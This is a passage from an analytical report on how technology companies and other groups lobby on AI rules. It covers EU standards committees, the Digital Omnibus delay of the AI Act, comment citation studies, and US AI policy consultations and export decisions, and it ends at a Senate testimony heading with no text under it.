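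By contrast, the Commission's February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. If civil society was still at 9%, the other three groups must have made up over 40%. That is possible, but a lot depends on who counts as independent. A self-employed consultant working for a technology company might choose that category. People who care about diversity may also have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, and the Commission doesn't say how many experts responded.

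Outsiders can't check who employs the experts on the standards committee. Its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Under its code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting should not reveal who else attended unless that is in the official minutes, which aren't public either. By comparison, the Commission's meeting log at least lists the organisations that lobbied.

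Seat counts are also a poor measure of who does the work. Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and a company can pay an engineer to attend them all. Most of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted saw prohibitive barriers for civil society, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the late AI standards (CEN and CENELEC (2025)), which may have made it even harder for small organisations to keep up.

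The EU pays four organisations to represent weaker interests across all standards, not only those on AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding a year | Role in the AI committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the group drafting standards on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
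| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

According to the Commission, this money covers most of the four organisations' costs. The four have more than a token presence, and other groups, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also take part. But the Commission's evaluation found that the four struggle with how long the process takes and what it costs to participate. Much of what the public can learn about the committee comes from ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC cited it to the Ombudsman as evidence of openness.

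### The Ombudsman's inquiry into the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients and ensure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor their work in detail, and in 2024 that standards of this kind form part of EU law.

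The Commission now accepted a central role in monitoring the process, but resisted making it more open. The 2024 ruling gives the public a right to see finished standards. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not law before it publishes the reference to a standard, and that releasing them would hurt CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also refused to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, arguing that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

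That is a fair objection to a ban, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, because the committee could keep its Microsoft engineers and still publish that they work for Microsoft. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

In a letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), Anjinho welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

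The decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, had reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies towards greater transparency, and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put that request in its headline, so someone who read only the headline could easily think the decision had gone against the Commission.

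The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act on suggestions, but legislators could change the rules. The Commission has proposed a replacement for the 2012 regulation on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Parliament and the Council could use it to require committees to publish who their members work for.

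## The Digital Omnibus and the delay of the AI Act

The standards for high-risk AI systems were still unfinished in November 2025, less than nine months before the rules that rely on them were due to apply. On 19 November the European Commission proposed to postpone those rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of two proposals. One, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would amend the AI Act. The other would amend several data laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

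Technology companies had asked for most of the main changes, and business had most of the meetings with the commissioners responsible for simplifying EU law. If access predicts outcomes, those changes should become law. The results so far are mixed. Parliament and the Council passed the AI proposal in the summer of 2026 with the delay that companies wanted, but they refused to drop a registration duty that companies had also lobbied against. The data proposal is still pending.

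### Budgets, meetings and focus groups

By October 2025 the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took these figures from the EU Transparency Register, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* reports that Meta had the largest budget, at €10 million, and that Microsoft and Apple each had €7 million. The ten biggest spenders' combined budget grew by more than a fifth in two years, from €40 million to €49 million. The rest of the industry's grew by about 40%, though some of that may come from first-time registrations.

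In the first half of 2025, technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. AI regulation and the code of practice were frequent topics. The two campaign groups describe this as more than one Commission meeting a day, which is true only if you count working days. The 146 Commission meetings made up roughly 1.5% of the entries added to the Commission's log in that period, when it was growing by about 1,600 entries a month across all subjects.

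None of these figures separates out meetings on the Omnibus. The closest available figure is from The Good Lobby, which reports that the 13 commissioners involved in the simplification agenda held 84% of their 2025 meetings with business. Commissioner Stéphane Séjourné had 84 meetings, all with business. But these commissioners also handle many subjects unrelated to AI or data.

Some of the contact took place in "reality checks," five online focus groups the Commission ran in September and October 2025. The AI Act group had ten participants from companies and two civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Some participants put the cost of compliance at €100,000 or more per high-risk system. All the cost figures the Commission lists from the meeting came from companies or a business association. They know their own costs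 best, but they also gain if officials believe the costs are high.

The staff document doesn't name the participants. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the attendance lists on 16 October 2025, in a request published on the website AsktheEU. The Commission extended its deadline to 27 November, eight days after it published the Omnibus, and eventually replied with four attachments.

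### Who answered the consultation

The Commission held a call for evidence on the Omnibus between 16 September and 14 October 2025. The mix of respondents was very different from that in its 2020 consultation on AI:

| Share of responses | AI policy paper, 2020 (1,215) | Digital Omnibus, 2025 (512) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 29% | 63% |
| Civil society, including consumer groups | 13% | 11% |
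| Academic and research institutions | 13% | 4% |
| Individuals | 33% | 10% |

Business sent about 323 responses, slightly fewer than the 352 it sent in 2020, but its share doubled because other groups sent far fewer. Responses fell from 406 to about 50 among individuals and from 152 to about 20 among academic institutions. The subject probably explains much of the decline, since the 2020 paper covered broad questions about AI, while the Omnibus concerned technical amendments to several laws. Four weeks was also a short time for a university or a small charity to prepare a reply.

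Most of the business respondents who commented on the high-risk rules, especially the large ones, wanted them to start later. Some asked for a year without penalties, and others wanted the rules postponed for 6 to 24 months or until the standards were ready. But many small and medium-sized companies asked for guidance, subsidised checks and simpler procedures instead, and didn't necessarily want the law changed. In a separate panel of 106 mostly small companies, the most popular form of help was templates and toolkits. Almost all the NGOs that responded opposed a delay, as did some standards organisations, partly because it might discourage companies from investing in compliance.

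The Commission received many more responses, 4,325, to its consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law that would target addictive features of social media. Most were short, and the total doesn't show how many came from companies or individuals. Logeart's evidence suggests that comments seldom change a text unless they propose something specific. Corporate Europe Observatory has accused technology companies of lobbying to weaken or stop this law too. Nine of the companies and associations it named, including Apple and TikTok, rejected its claims, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, a web page that collects companies' replies to allegations.

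### Requests and proposed text side by side

Two months after the Commission published the Omnibus, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared eight of its changes with companies' submissions and lobbying papers. Seven of the eight closely matched what technology companies had asked for, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). The groups' comparison, *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), quotes requests from companies and four trade associations that lobby for large technology companies: DigitalEurope, Dot Europe, CCIA and the Information Technology Industry Council.

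Two of the changes concern high-risk AI. One was the delay, and the other would have ended the registration of systems in high-risk areas, such as hiring, that their providers have judged not to be high-risk.

| | Start of the high-risk duties | Registration of self-exempted systems |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts | The provider enters the system in an EU database |
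| Industry's requests | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after the standards are published. CCIA: at least 12 months after standards, codes or guidance. Meta: pause the whole act | Dot Europe: no registration if the provider gives concrete reasons. DigitalEurope: abolish registration and the databases |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | 6 months (12 for products) after the Commission confirms that enough support is available, and no later than 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for products) | Delete the duty |
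| Final law, July 2026 | 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for products) | The duty stays, but providers have to enter less information |

The Commission proposed what Dot Europe had asked for on registration. In *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, the Commission argued that the burden wasn't justified for systems that are not high-risk. This assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, which the register helps outsiders check. The campaign groups overstated the effect when they wrote that the change would remove any possibility of public oversight, because an authority could still have asked for the provider's written assessment, though it would first have had to find out that the system existed.

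The delay matches industry's requests less closely. The Commission adopted industry's idea of starting the grace period when standards or other support became available, but it gave most companies six months instead of 12. It also set a final date, which none of the three quoted requests had included.

Some of the other matches are weaker still. Google wanted to let companies refuse people's requests to see their own data if answering would take "disproportionate effort." The Commission proposed allowing refusals when a person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection. Both versions would help companies, but the Commission's wouldn't let a company refuse a request simply because answering it would take a lot of work.

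The comparison also starts from changes that companies liked, so it provides little evidence about requests the Commission turned down. Meta, for example, didn't get a pause of the whole AI Act. Several large businesses, mostly from outside Europe, wanted to revise the threshold above which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, but the Commission's slides list no such change. Companies also disliked parts of the package. Fifteen industry groups warned that a plan to let people set their consent choices centrally would create legal uncertainty and burden smaller companies, according to MLex's *Consent provision in EU 'digital omnibus' raises concerns, industry groups say*.

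The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the companies and associations to respond to the comparison. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not reply, and CCIA declined to comment. DigitalEurope (2026) replied that it welcomed the chance to clarify its positions. Companies have defended their lobbying in general by saying it helps lawmakers understand complex markets.

The Commission describes its amendments as technical and says they keep the same protection for fundamental rights. It also gives its own reasons for several of them. According to its slides, for example, the narrower definition of personal data reflects a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. But the Commission also reports in the same slides that stakeholders made no general call to reopen the GDPR and wanted only targeted changes. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for Parliament's internal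 market committee, separates the package's administrative simplifications from its more substantive changes, which suggests that not all of it is technical.

### What Parliament and the Council changed

Companies turned to Parliament as soon as the Commission published its proposals. Meta met four members of far-right parties in one week of December 2025, and most of those meetings were at least partly about the Omnibus. The campaign groups count 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members in the current term, compared with one in the whole last term. Part of that increase comes from the stricter reporting rules, but members' declared meetings overall only quadrupled in the first year of the term, so Meta's approach probably did change.

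More than 130 civil society organisations and trade unions opposed the package. Transparency International EU also objected to the member Parliament had chosen to steer the Digital Omnibus. Its *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* pointed out that she had worked at Meta and said she had failed to declare this as a potential conflict of interest.

According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council gave final approval to the AI proposal on 29 June 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates. This gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed, but the start no longer depends on when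 the standards are ready. If the standards appear in October 2027, companies will have about two months to apply them, whereas DigitalEurope had wanted at least 12.

The legislators kept the registration duty because registration, in the words of the law's preamble, "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability." Here the companies had won over the Commission and still lost. Of the eight changes in the campaign groups' comparison, Parliament and the Council have so far adopted two:

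| Proposed change | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Delay of the high-risk duties | Adopted, with fixed dates |
| Use of sensitive data to correct bias in all AI systems, not only high-risk ones | Adopted, with tighter wording |
| No registration of self-exempted systems | Dropped |
| Narrower definition of personal data | Pending, but the Council wants to keep the current definition |
| Easier use of personal data to train AI | Pending, with the Council in favour |
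| Easier refusal of people's requests to see their data | Pending |
| More decisions by automated systems alone | Pending |
| Looser consent rules for cookies | Pending |

Google had asked that the permission to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, apply to all AI systems and general-purpose models, and in the final law it does. But the legislators allow this use only where it is "strictly necessary," while the Commission had proposed "necessary." A provider also has to show that other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't be enough.

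The legislators also made changes the Commission hadn't proposed. They banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission had wanted to shift another duty, making sure that staff understand AI, from companies to itself and the member states. The legislators restored part of that duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

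One late addition favoured industry, though mainly manufacturers rather than the large technology companies. Machinery makers had been among the industries asking for rules specific to their sector. The final law takes machinery out of most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The Commission's November 2025 proposal hadn't amended the machinery law, so comparing only that text with companies' requests would miss this change.

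The law also removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a power that Nemitz and Oueslati had wanted it to use for the code on general-purpose AI. According to the preamble, codes have limited legal effect and so don't need such approval. But the Commission has lost one way to pressure companies that refuse to sign.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause on AI regulation. The law even gives the AI Office new power to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group.

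The data proposal is moving more slowly. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR part, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores members on privacy. National governments announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and clarify the rules on data from which a company has removed the names. This would reverse the first change on the campaign groups' list.

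*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that EU governments support wider use of personal data for AI training. The campaign groups call this a top priority of the technology lobby, and almost every company and association had pressed for it. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said the agreement maintained high standards of data privacy (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The Council still has to negotiate with Parliament.

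### Other explanations for the changes

Late standards are the official reason for the delay, and a strong one. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also cites them. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to meet the act's broad requirements. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that supervise the rules, so some delay would have been likely even if no technology company had asked for one. Industry supplies many of the experts on the standards committee that was late, but the lateness alone isn't evidence that anyone deliberately slowed the work.

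The push for competitiveness explains the proposal to end registration better than unfinished standards do, because a company doesn't need a standard to fill in a database entry. The Commission had made simplification a priority for its whole term, and on 23 October 2025 the EU's heads of government called for further ambitious simplification packages, including on digital rules. A Commission looking for duties to cut would naturally consider the ones that companies complained about. That makes lobbying more effective, but it doesn't show that lobbying was the original cause of the proposal.

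The hurry to simplify may also have made the Commission rely more on what companies told it. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) says the Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment, in which officials normally compare the costs and benefits of several options. Without one, the Commission had fewer other estimates to compare with the companies' own cost estimates.

The effect of pressure from the US government is harder to judge. Vice-President JD Vance criticised Europe over free speech in February 2025, and President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. In late October, Kroet reported that the Commission said it was not considering a pause in implementing the AI rules. Three weeks later it proposed to delay the high-risk duties. The standards had already been late for months, so their lateness doesn't explain why the Commission's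 public position changed so quickly. But the Commission may only have been keeping an unfinished proposal quiet, and the American complaints that Kroet describes were largely about the EU's platform rules. The campaign groups claim that US pressure caused the delay, but they offer little evidence beyond the timing.

On the data proposal, the German government probably had more influence. It circulated a position paper that called for limits on people's right to see their own data, and the campaign groups describe the paper as influential. They also found that Google had sent the German government suggestions in August 2025. Companies may therefore have reached the Commission through a national government, as Aleph Alpha and Mistral did in 2023. But Google's wording on this right differs from the Commission's, so the documents show only that Google, the German government and the Commission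 all wanted to restrict it.

The campaign groups themselves think that insurers, not technology companies, were decisive in changing the proposed rules on automated decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice restricted the use of automated credit scores in decisions such as whether to grant a loan. The trade association Insurance Europe then asked the EU to clarify that the GDPR doesn't prohibit automated decisions in advance and only gives people a right to object to them. The Commission's text would let a company make an automated decision that is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made it. Large platforms would benefit too, because they could automate more of their content moderation. If this change becomes law, it will look like a success for the technology lobby, although insurers may have influenced it more.

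## Who comments on US AI policy and what their comments contain

Businesses send more of the detailed comments on US AI policy than any other group, but they cite fewer sources in them than universities, civil society groups or trade associations do. Tran and colleagues found this by extracting the sources from 2,664 comments that federal agencies received on AI. The result is some evidence against the view that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues didn't compare the comments with what the agencies did next, so the result doesn't show whether companies get the rules they want.

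### How the study selected and read the comments

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, for eight terms such as "large language model." They read through the 208 results and kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. These dockets had received 13,698 comments in total.

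Tran and colleagues then removed 10,452 of these comments because they were shorter than two pages. Individuals had written 8,327 of those, and nearly all the rest were form letters. They also removed unreadable files, supplementary attachments and near-identical copies. Of the 2,664 comments left, 709 came from businesses. One of the regressions lists only 26 dockets, so 14 of the 40 apparently had no comments left after this filtering. Excluding short comments makes sense in a study of evidence, since a one-paragraph comment seldom cites anything, but it means the results describe organised commenters and not the public.

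The team marked the citations in about 100 comments by hand, then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract the citations from all the comments, using separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. In a check against the hand-marked comments, about 80% of the citations the model extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations present. These errors could bias the comparison if the model handled one group's citation style worse than another's, but it did about equally well on links and footnotes, so this probably isn't a serious problem.

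The resulting set of 26,540 cited sources was 54% websites, 20% research articles, 19% government documents and 6% legal sources, such as statutes and court cases.

### What each group cites

Tran and colleagues compared the number of citations in comments of equal length, because a simple count would favour whoever writes the longest comments. They used a negative binomial regression, the method Alves applied to firms' meetings. The model also adjusts for each organisation's habits and for differences between dockets, since some agencies ask questions that call for more evidence.

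| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Implied number in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Every group differs significantly from business in citations, but the top four don't differ significantly from each other. Length matters as much as the type of commenter. In the model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a company's comment has about as many as a university's comment half its length.

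The groups also cite different kinds of source. The next table gives each group's citations relative to business, again at equal length, and leaves a dash where the difference could be due to chance:

| Commenter | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | about 8 | – | – | – |
| Government bodies | 5.6 | 3.4 | – | – |
| Civil society | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
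| Trade associations and coalitions | – | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Universities tend to cite research, and government bodies tend to cite other government bodies. Civil society groups cite more sources of every kind. Trade associations cite about as much research as the companies they represent but over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies base their comments on informal sources and leave the legal argument to their associations. Anyone who analysed only the companies' comments would therefore underestimate how well industry argues its case.

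### Who cites their own work

Evidence counts for less when the commenter produced it. Tran and colleagues recorded a self-citation when a link led to the commenter's own website or a cited paper had an author from the commenter's organisation. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 56% cited themselves at least once. Self-citation was common among all types of commenter, and no type did it reliably more than another. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to do it most, because earlier research on public health consultations had found that pattern.

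The top 5% of commenters, 38 organisations, made 55% of the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that if comments carry a risk of information capture, it comes from organisations that repeatedly submit their own evidence, whatever their sector.

About 40% of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. The paper's discussion also suggests that businesses cite their own research most often, which doesn't match these figures. Businesses stand out only in how much of their own research that they cite is preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), at 64% compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on just 117 citations. Across all commenters, preprints made up 42% of research citations, with no reliable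 difference between groups, so it isn't unusual for an AI company to cite one.

The method can't detect research that a commenter paid for. If a bank cited the Volcker Rule study its trade group had funded, for example, the study would count as independent academic research under Tran and colleagues' definition. The true share of evidence that commenters helped produce is therefore probably higher, and most of the difference probably comes from organisations that can afford to commission research.

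### Why few citations don't rule out an information advantage

Companies' comments on AI policy contain less research and law than other commenters' do. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies use the volume or complexity of what they submit to capture policy. The finding is limited to comments, and the same companies also lobby, testify in Congress and talk to the press.

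The main comparison holds length constant, but Wagner's theory is about volume. A company that wrote five times as much as a university would look poorly sourced in the regression and still give officials more to read. The raw totals partly address this problem, at least for research. Civil society commenters cited 1,302 research works, universities 1,146, businesses 748 and trade associations 443, so businesses and their associations together cited fewer than civil society. Tran and colleagues also left out supplementary attachments, which might contain the bulkiest material, but only 165 submissions had more than one attachment.

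The most valuable information in a comment may have no source to cite. An AI developer can tell an agency what a safety test costs or how often its model fails without a footnote, because the facts come from inside the company. Outsiders can't cite or check those facts. Tran and colleagues interpret the thin sourcing of business comments as reliance on status and experience, but it could equally reflect an information advantage. Telling which explanation is right would require reading the uncited claims, and the study covers only the cited ones.

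Tran and colleagues also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers," political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen a decision-maker's range of options. They describe businesses as "issue advocates," who narrow it. The evidence for this is weak. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't record which policies a comment supports or why it cites a source. The number of sources therefore can't show whether a commenter is presenting the options fairly, since a campaign group can cite 40 sources that all support the same ban.

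The largest gap is the lack of data on whether comments influenced regulation. Many of the 40 dockets were requests for information that never led to a regulation, so there was no final text to compare with the comments. A company with four citations could have gotten more of what it wanted than a university with ten.

### Comments that agencies answer and reject

Research on other US rules shows that an agency's attention to a comment is a poor measure of the comment's influence. Agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). They usually respond in the text accompanying the final rule, citing particular comments and explaining why they agree or disagree. A trade association cited there 30 times may therefore look more influential than it was.

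According to Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their freedom to decide.

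At most the remaining third of citations reflect a comment's influence, since an agency may change a rule for its own reasons and cite a comment that happens to agree. Love's finding is compatible with business having influence, and Tran and colleagues also summarise work by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules.

The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies were most willing to clarify wording, which they did more than half the time when asked. Comments about a rule's legal basis got much more detailed replies than others but rarely changed the policy.

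Trade associations' legal arguments may seldom persuade an agency, but an association that plans to sue has good reason to make them anyway. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes earlier research which found that organised interests tend to submit massive comments that seem intended for "packing the record" before litigation. Tran and colleagues' data fit this pattern better for associations than for individual companies, although legal sources are a small part of what either group cites.

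### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan consultation is the best documented on US AI policy. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write a plan within 180 days to strengthen American leadership in AI. The White House science office published a request for information in February, and comments closed on 15 March. *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) lists academia, industry groups, private companies and state, local and tribal governments among those the administration had wanted to hear from. Most of the responses came from people outside these groups.

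*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, analysed all 10,068 responses. IFP used AI to build a searchable database of the recommendations. Individuals sent 9,313 responses, about 93%. More than 90% of these were very short and negative, with no policy proposal, and about 95% concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. IFP found 721 responses from organisations and treated them as the most likely to contain substantive ideas.

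The official archive of the responses is on the website of NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research. Tran and colleagues downloaded comments from the same site, so most of the short comments they removed were probably Action Plan responses.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the same responses with a language model and arrived at a very different-looking breakdown:

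| Group | Responses |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 16 |
| Other technology companies and venture capital firms | 249 |
| "Civil society" | 9,318 |
| Discarded as unserious, off-topic or too vague | 485 |

On these figures, civil society sent 97% of the usable responses, but the category includes individuals, every trade association and large companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase. The table doesn't show how many NGOs took part, though a lobbyist could use it to argue that civil society dominated the consultation. The discarded responses included one that said AI had "no place in the future of America." It proposes nothing an official could act on, but it is a clear opinion about AI policy, and discarding such comments makes the public look less hostile to AI than it was.

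Individuals don't always dominate AI consultations to this extent. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares consultations in three countries, found that individuals sent 36% of the responses in Australia, firms 24% and non-profits 14%. It attributes the differences between countries to how each government publicised and designed its consultation and to what worried people there. Copyright campaigns probably helped raise the share of individuals in the US. The near-identical comments that Tran and colleagues found include one from an animation artist and one from a small business owner, who both objected, in the same words, to copyright exceptions that they said OpenAI and Google had demanded.

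### What they asked for and what the plan contains

Technology companies wanted different things from the AI Action Plan. Carvão and colleagues read 45 responses closely and found that most large developers and venture capital firms wanted speed and few rules, while older suppliers such as IBM and Microsoft emphasized trust and documentation more. Anthropic was the main company to ask for safety requirements. IFP found that the leading AI developers as a group focused on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

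The White House published the plan in July 2025. It met some of the main requests and ignored others:

| Request | Who asked | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law that overrides state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, General Catalyst Institute | Partly met: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding |
| Support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt | Meta, IBM | Met |
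| Shared computing power for researchers | Universities and others | Met in principle, with no guaranteed budget |
| Compulsory testing of models if evidence shows critical national security risks | Anthropic | Partly met: the government should test leading models together with their developers, but testing isn't compulsory |
| Legally enforceable bias audits | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Not met: the plan wants references to diversity removed from the government's AI risk guidelines |
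| Stronger copyright protection for creators | Many individuals | Not addressed |

Companies did better than civil rights groups, but they probably would have even if no one had commented. The executive order that started the process was called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI," so the administration had chosen its direction before the first response arrived. Companies that wanted fewer rules were asking for something the president had already promised. Anthropic, which had the same standing as other large developers, asked instead for a new obligation and got only part of what it wanted.

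The plan's support for open models isn't good evidence of corporate influence either. Both companies and academic research bodies praised open-source AI, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025), so an official who read only the universities' responses could have written much the same passage. State laws are a better test, because companies and civil society groups disagreed about them. Google warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment," while civil society groups tended to welcome experiments by the states. The plan leaned towards the companies' position, although it can't override a state law by itself.

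The plan didn't address copyright, so artists got no new protection, developers got no new exception, and the question stayed with the courts. Thousands of short comments evidently didn't persuade the White House to act. Their number may have made it more cautious about siding openly with the developers, but nothing in the public record shows whether it did.

The plan is a list of recommendations. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the three executive orders published with the plan do bind federal agencies. One speeds up permits for data centres, a common request in the comments on infrastructure. Another promotes exports of American AI. The plan called for a programme to gather proposals for "full-stack AI export packages" from industry consortia, and the Commerce Department has since requested them, according to the consultancy ML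 Strategies. The third order concerns "woke AI" in government and matches none of the requests in the table.

### Chip rules and decisions made by the president

Some of the most valuable US decisions on AI never go through an ordinary consultation. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual requirement to propose a rule and take comments first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that decides which AI chips companies may sell abroad, can therefore issue a rule that outsiders haven't officially seen.

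In January 2025, the National Foreign Trade Council (2025) and other trade associations, including the chip industry's, wrote to President Biden asking officials to stop issuing last-minute rules "absent industry consultation." That same week, the administration released the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Four months later, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under President Trump said it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The associations got what they wanted, but the change of president makes it hard to credit their lobbying.

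When OIRA reviews an export rule, outsiders can ask for a meeting. OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings* describes a 30-minute call in which officials listen, may ask a question, and don't share the draft. OIRA later publishes any documents the visitors shared. For an ordinary rule, a visitor can prepare by reading the published proposal. If there is no proposal, the visitor has to guess what the draft contains or hear about it from somebody in government. A large chip company is much more likely than a small research group to have such a contact, but the meeting log would show one meeting for each.

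OIRA's records are also a poor guide to decisions that the president has already made. In January 2026, BIS said it would consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the rule followed President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that the US would allow these exports. Anyone who met OIRA in the five weeks between the two announcements could still have argued about the security conditions, but the president had already decided to allow the exports.

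Nvidia had access at a higher level. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bypassed the bureaucracy and dealt directly with the president after the company's lobbyists had struggled in Washington. Asked in August 2025 about selling China a weaker version of a newer chip, Trump said of Huang, "I think he's coming to see me again about that." This is unusually good evidence of access because it comes from the official who made the H200 decision, but it doesn't show that Huang's visits caused that decision. Trump said that allowing the exports would strengthen national security, and Nvidia's competitor AMD benefited from the same rule.

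Executive orders leave even less of a public record. In June 2026 the president signed an order on AI and security that gives the government up to 30 days of access to certain powerful models before a developer shares them with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. The industry officials got most of the reduction they wanted, which counts as a lobbying success. But there was no docket, so outsiders can't see who asked for 14 days, who wanted to keep 90, or what reasons they gave.

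### Who testifies in the Senate

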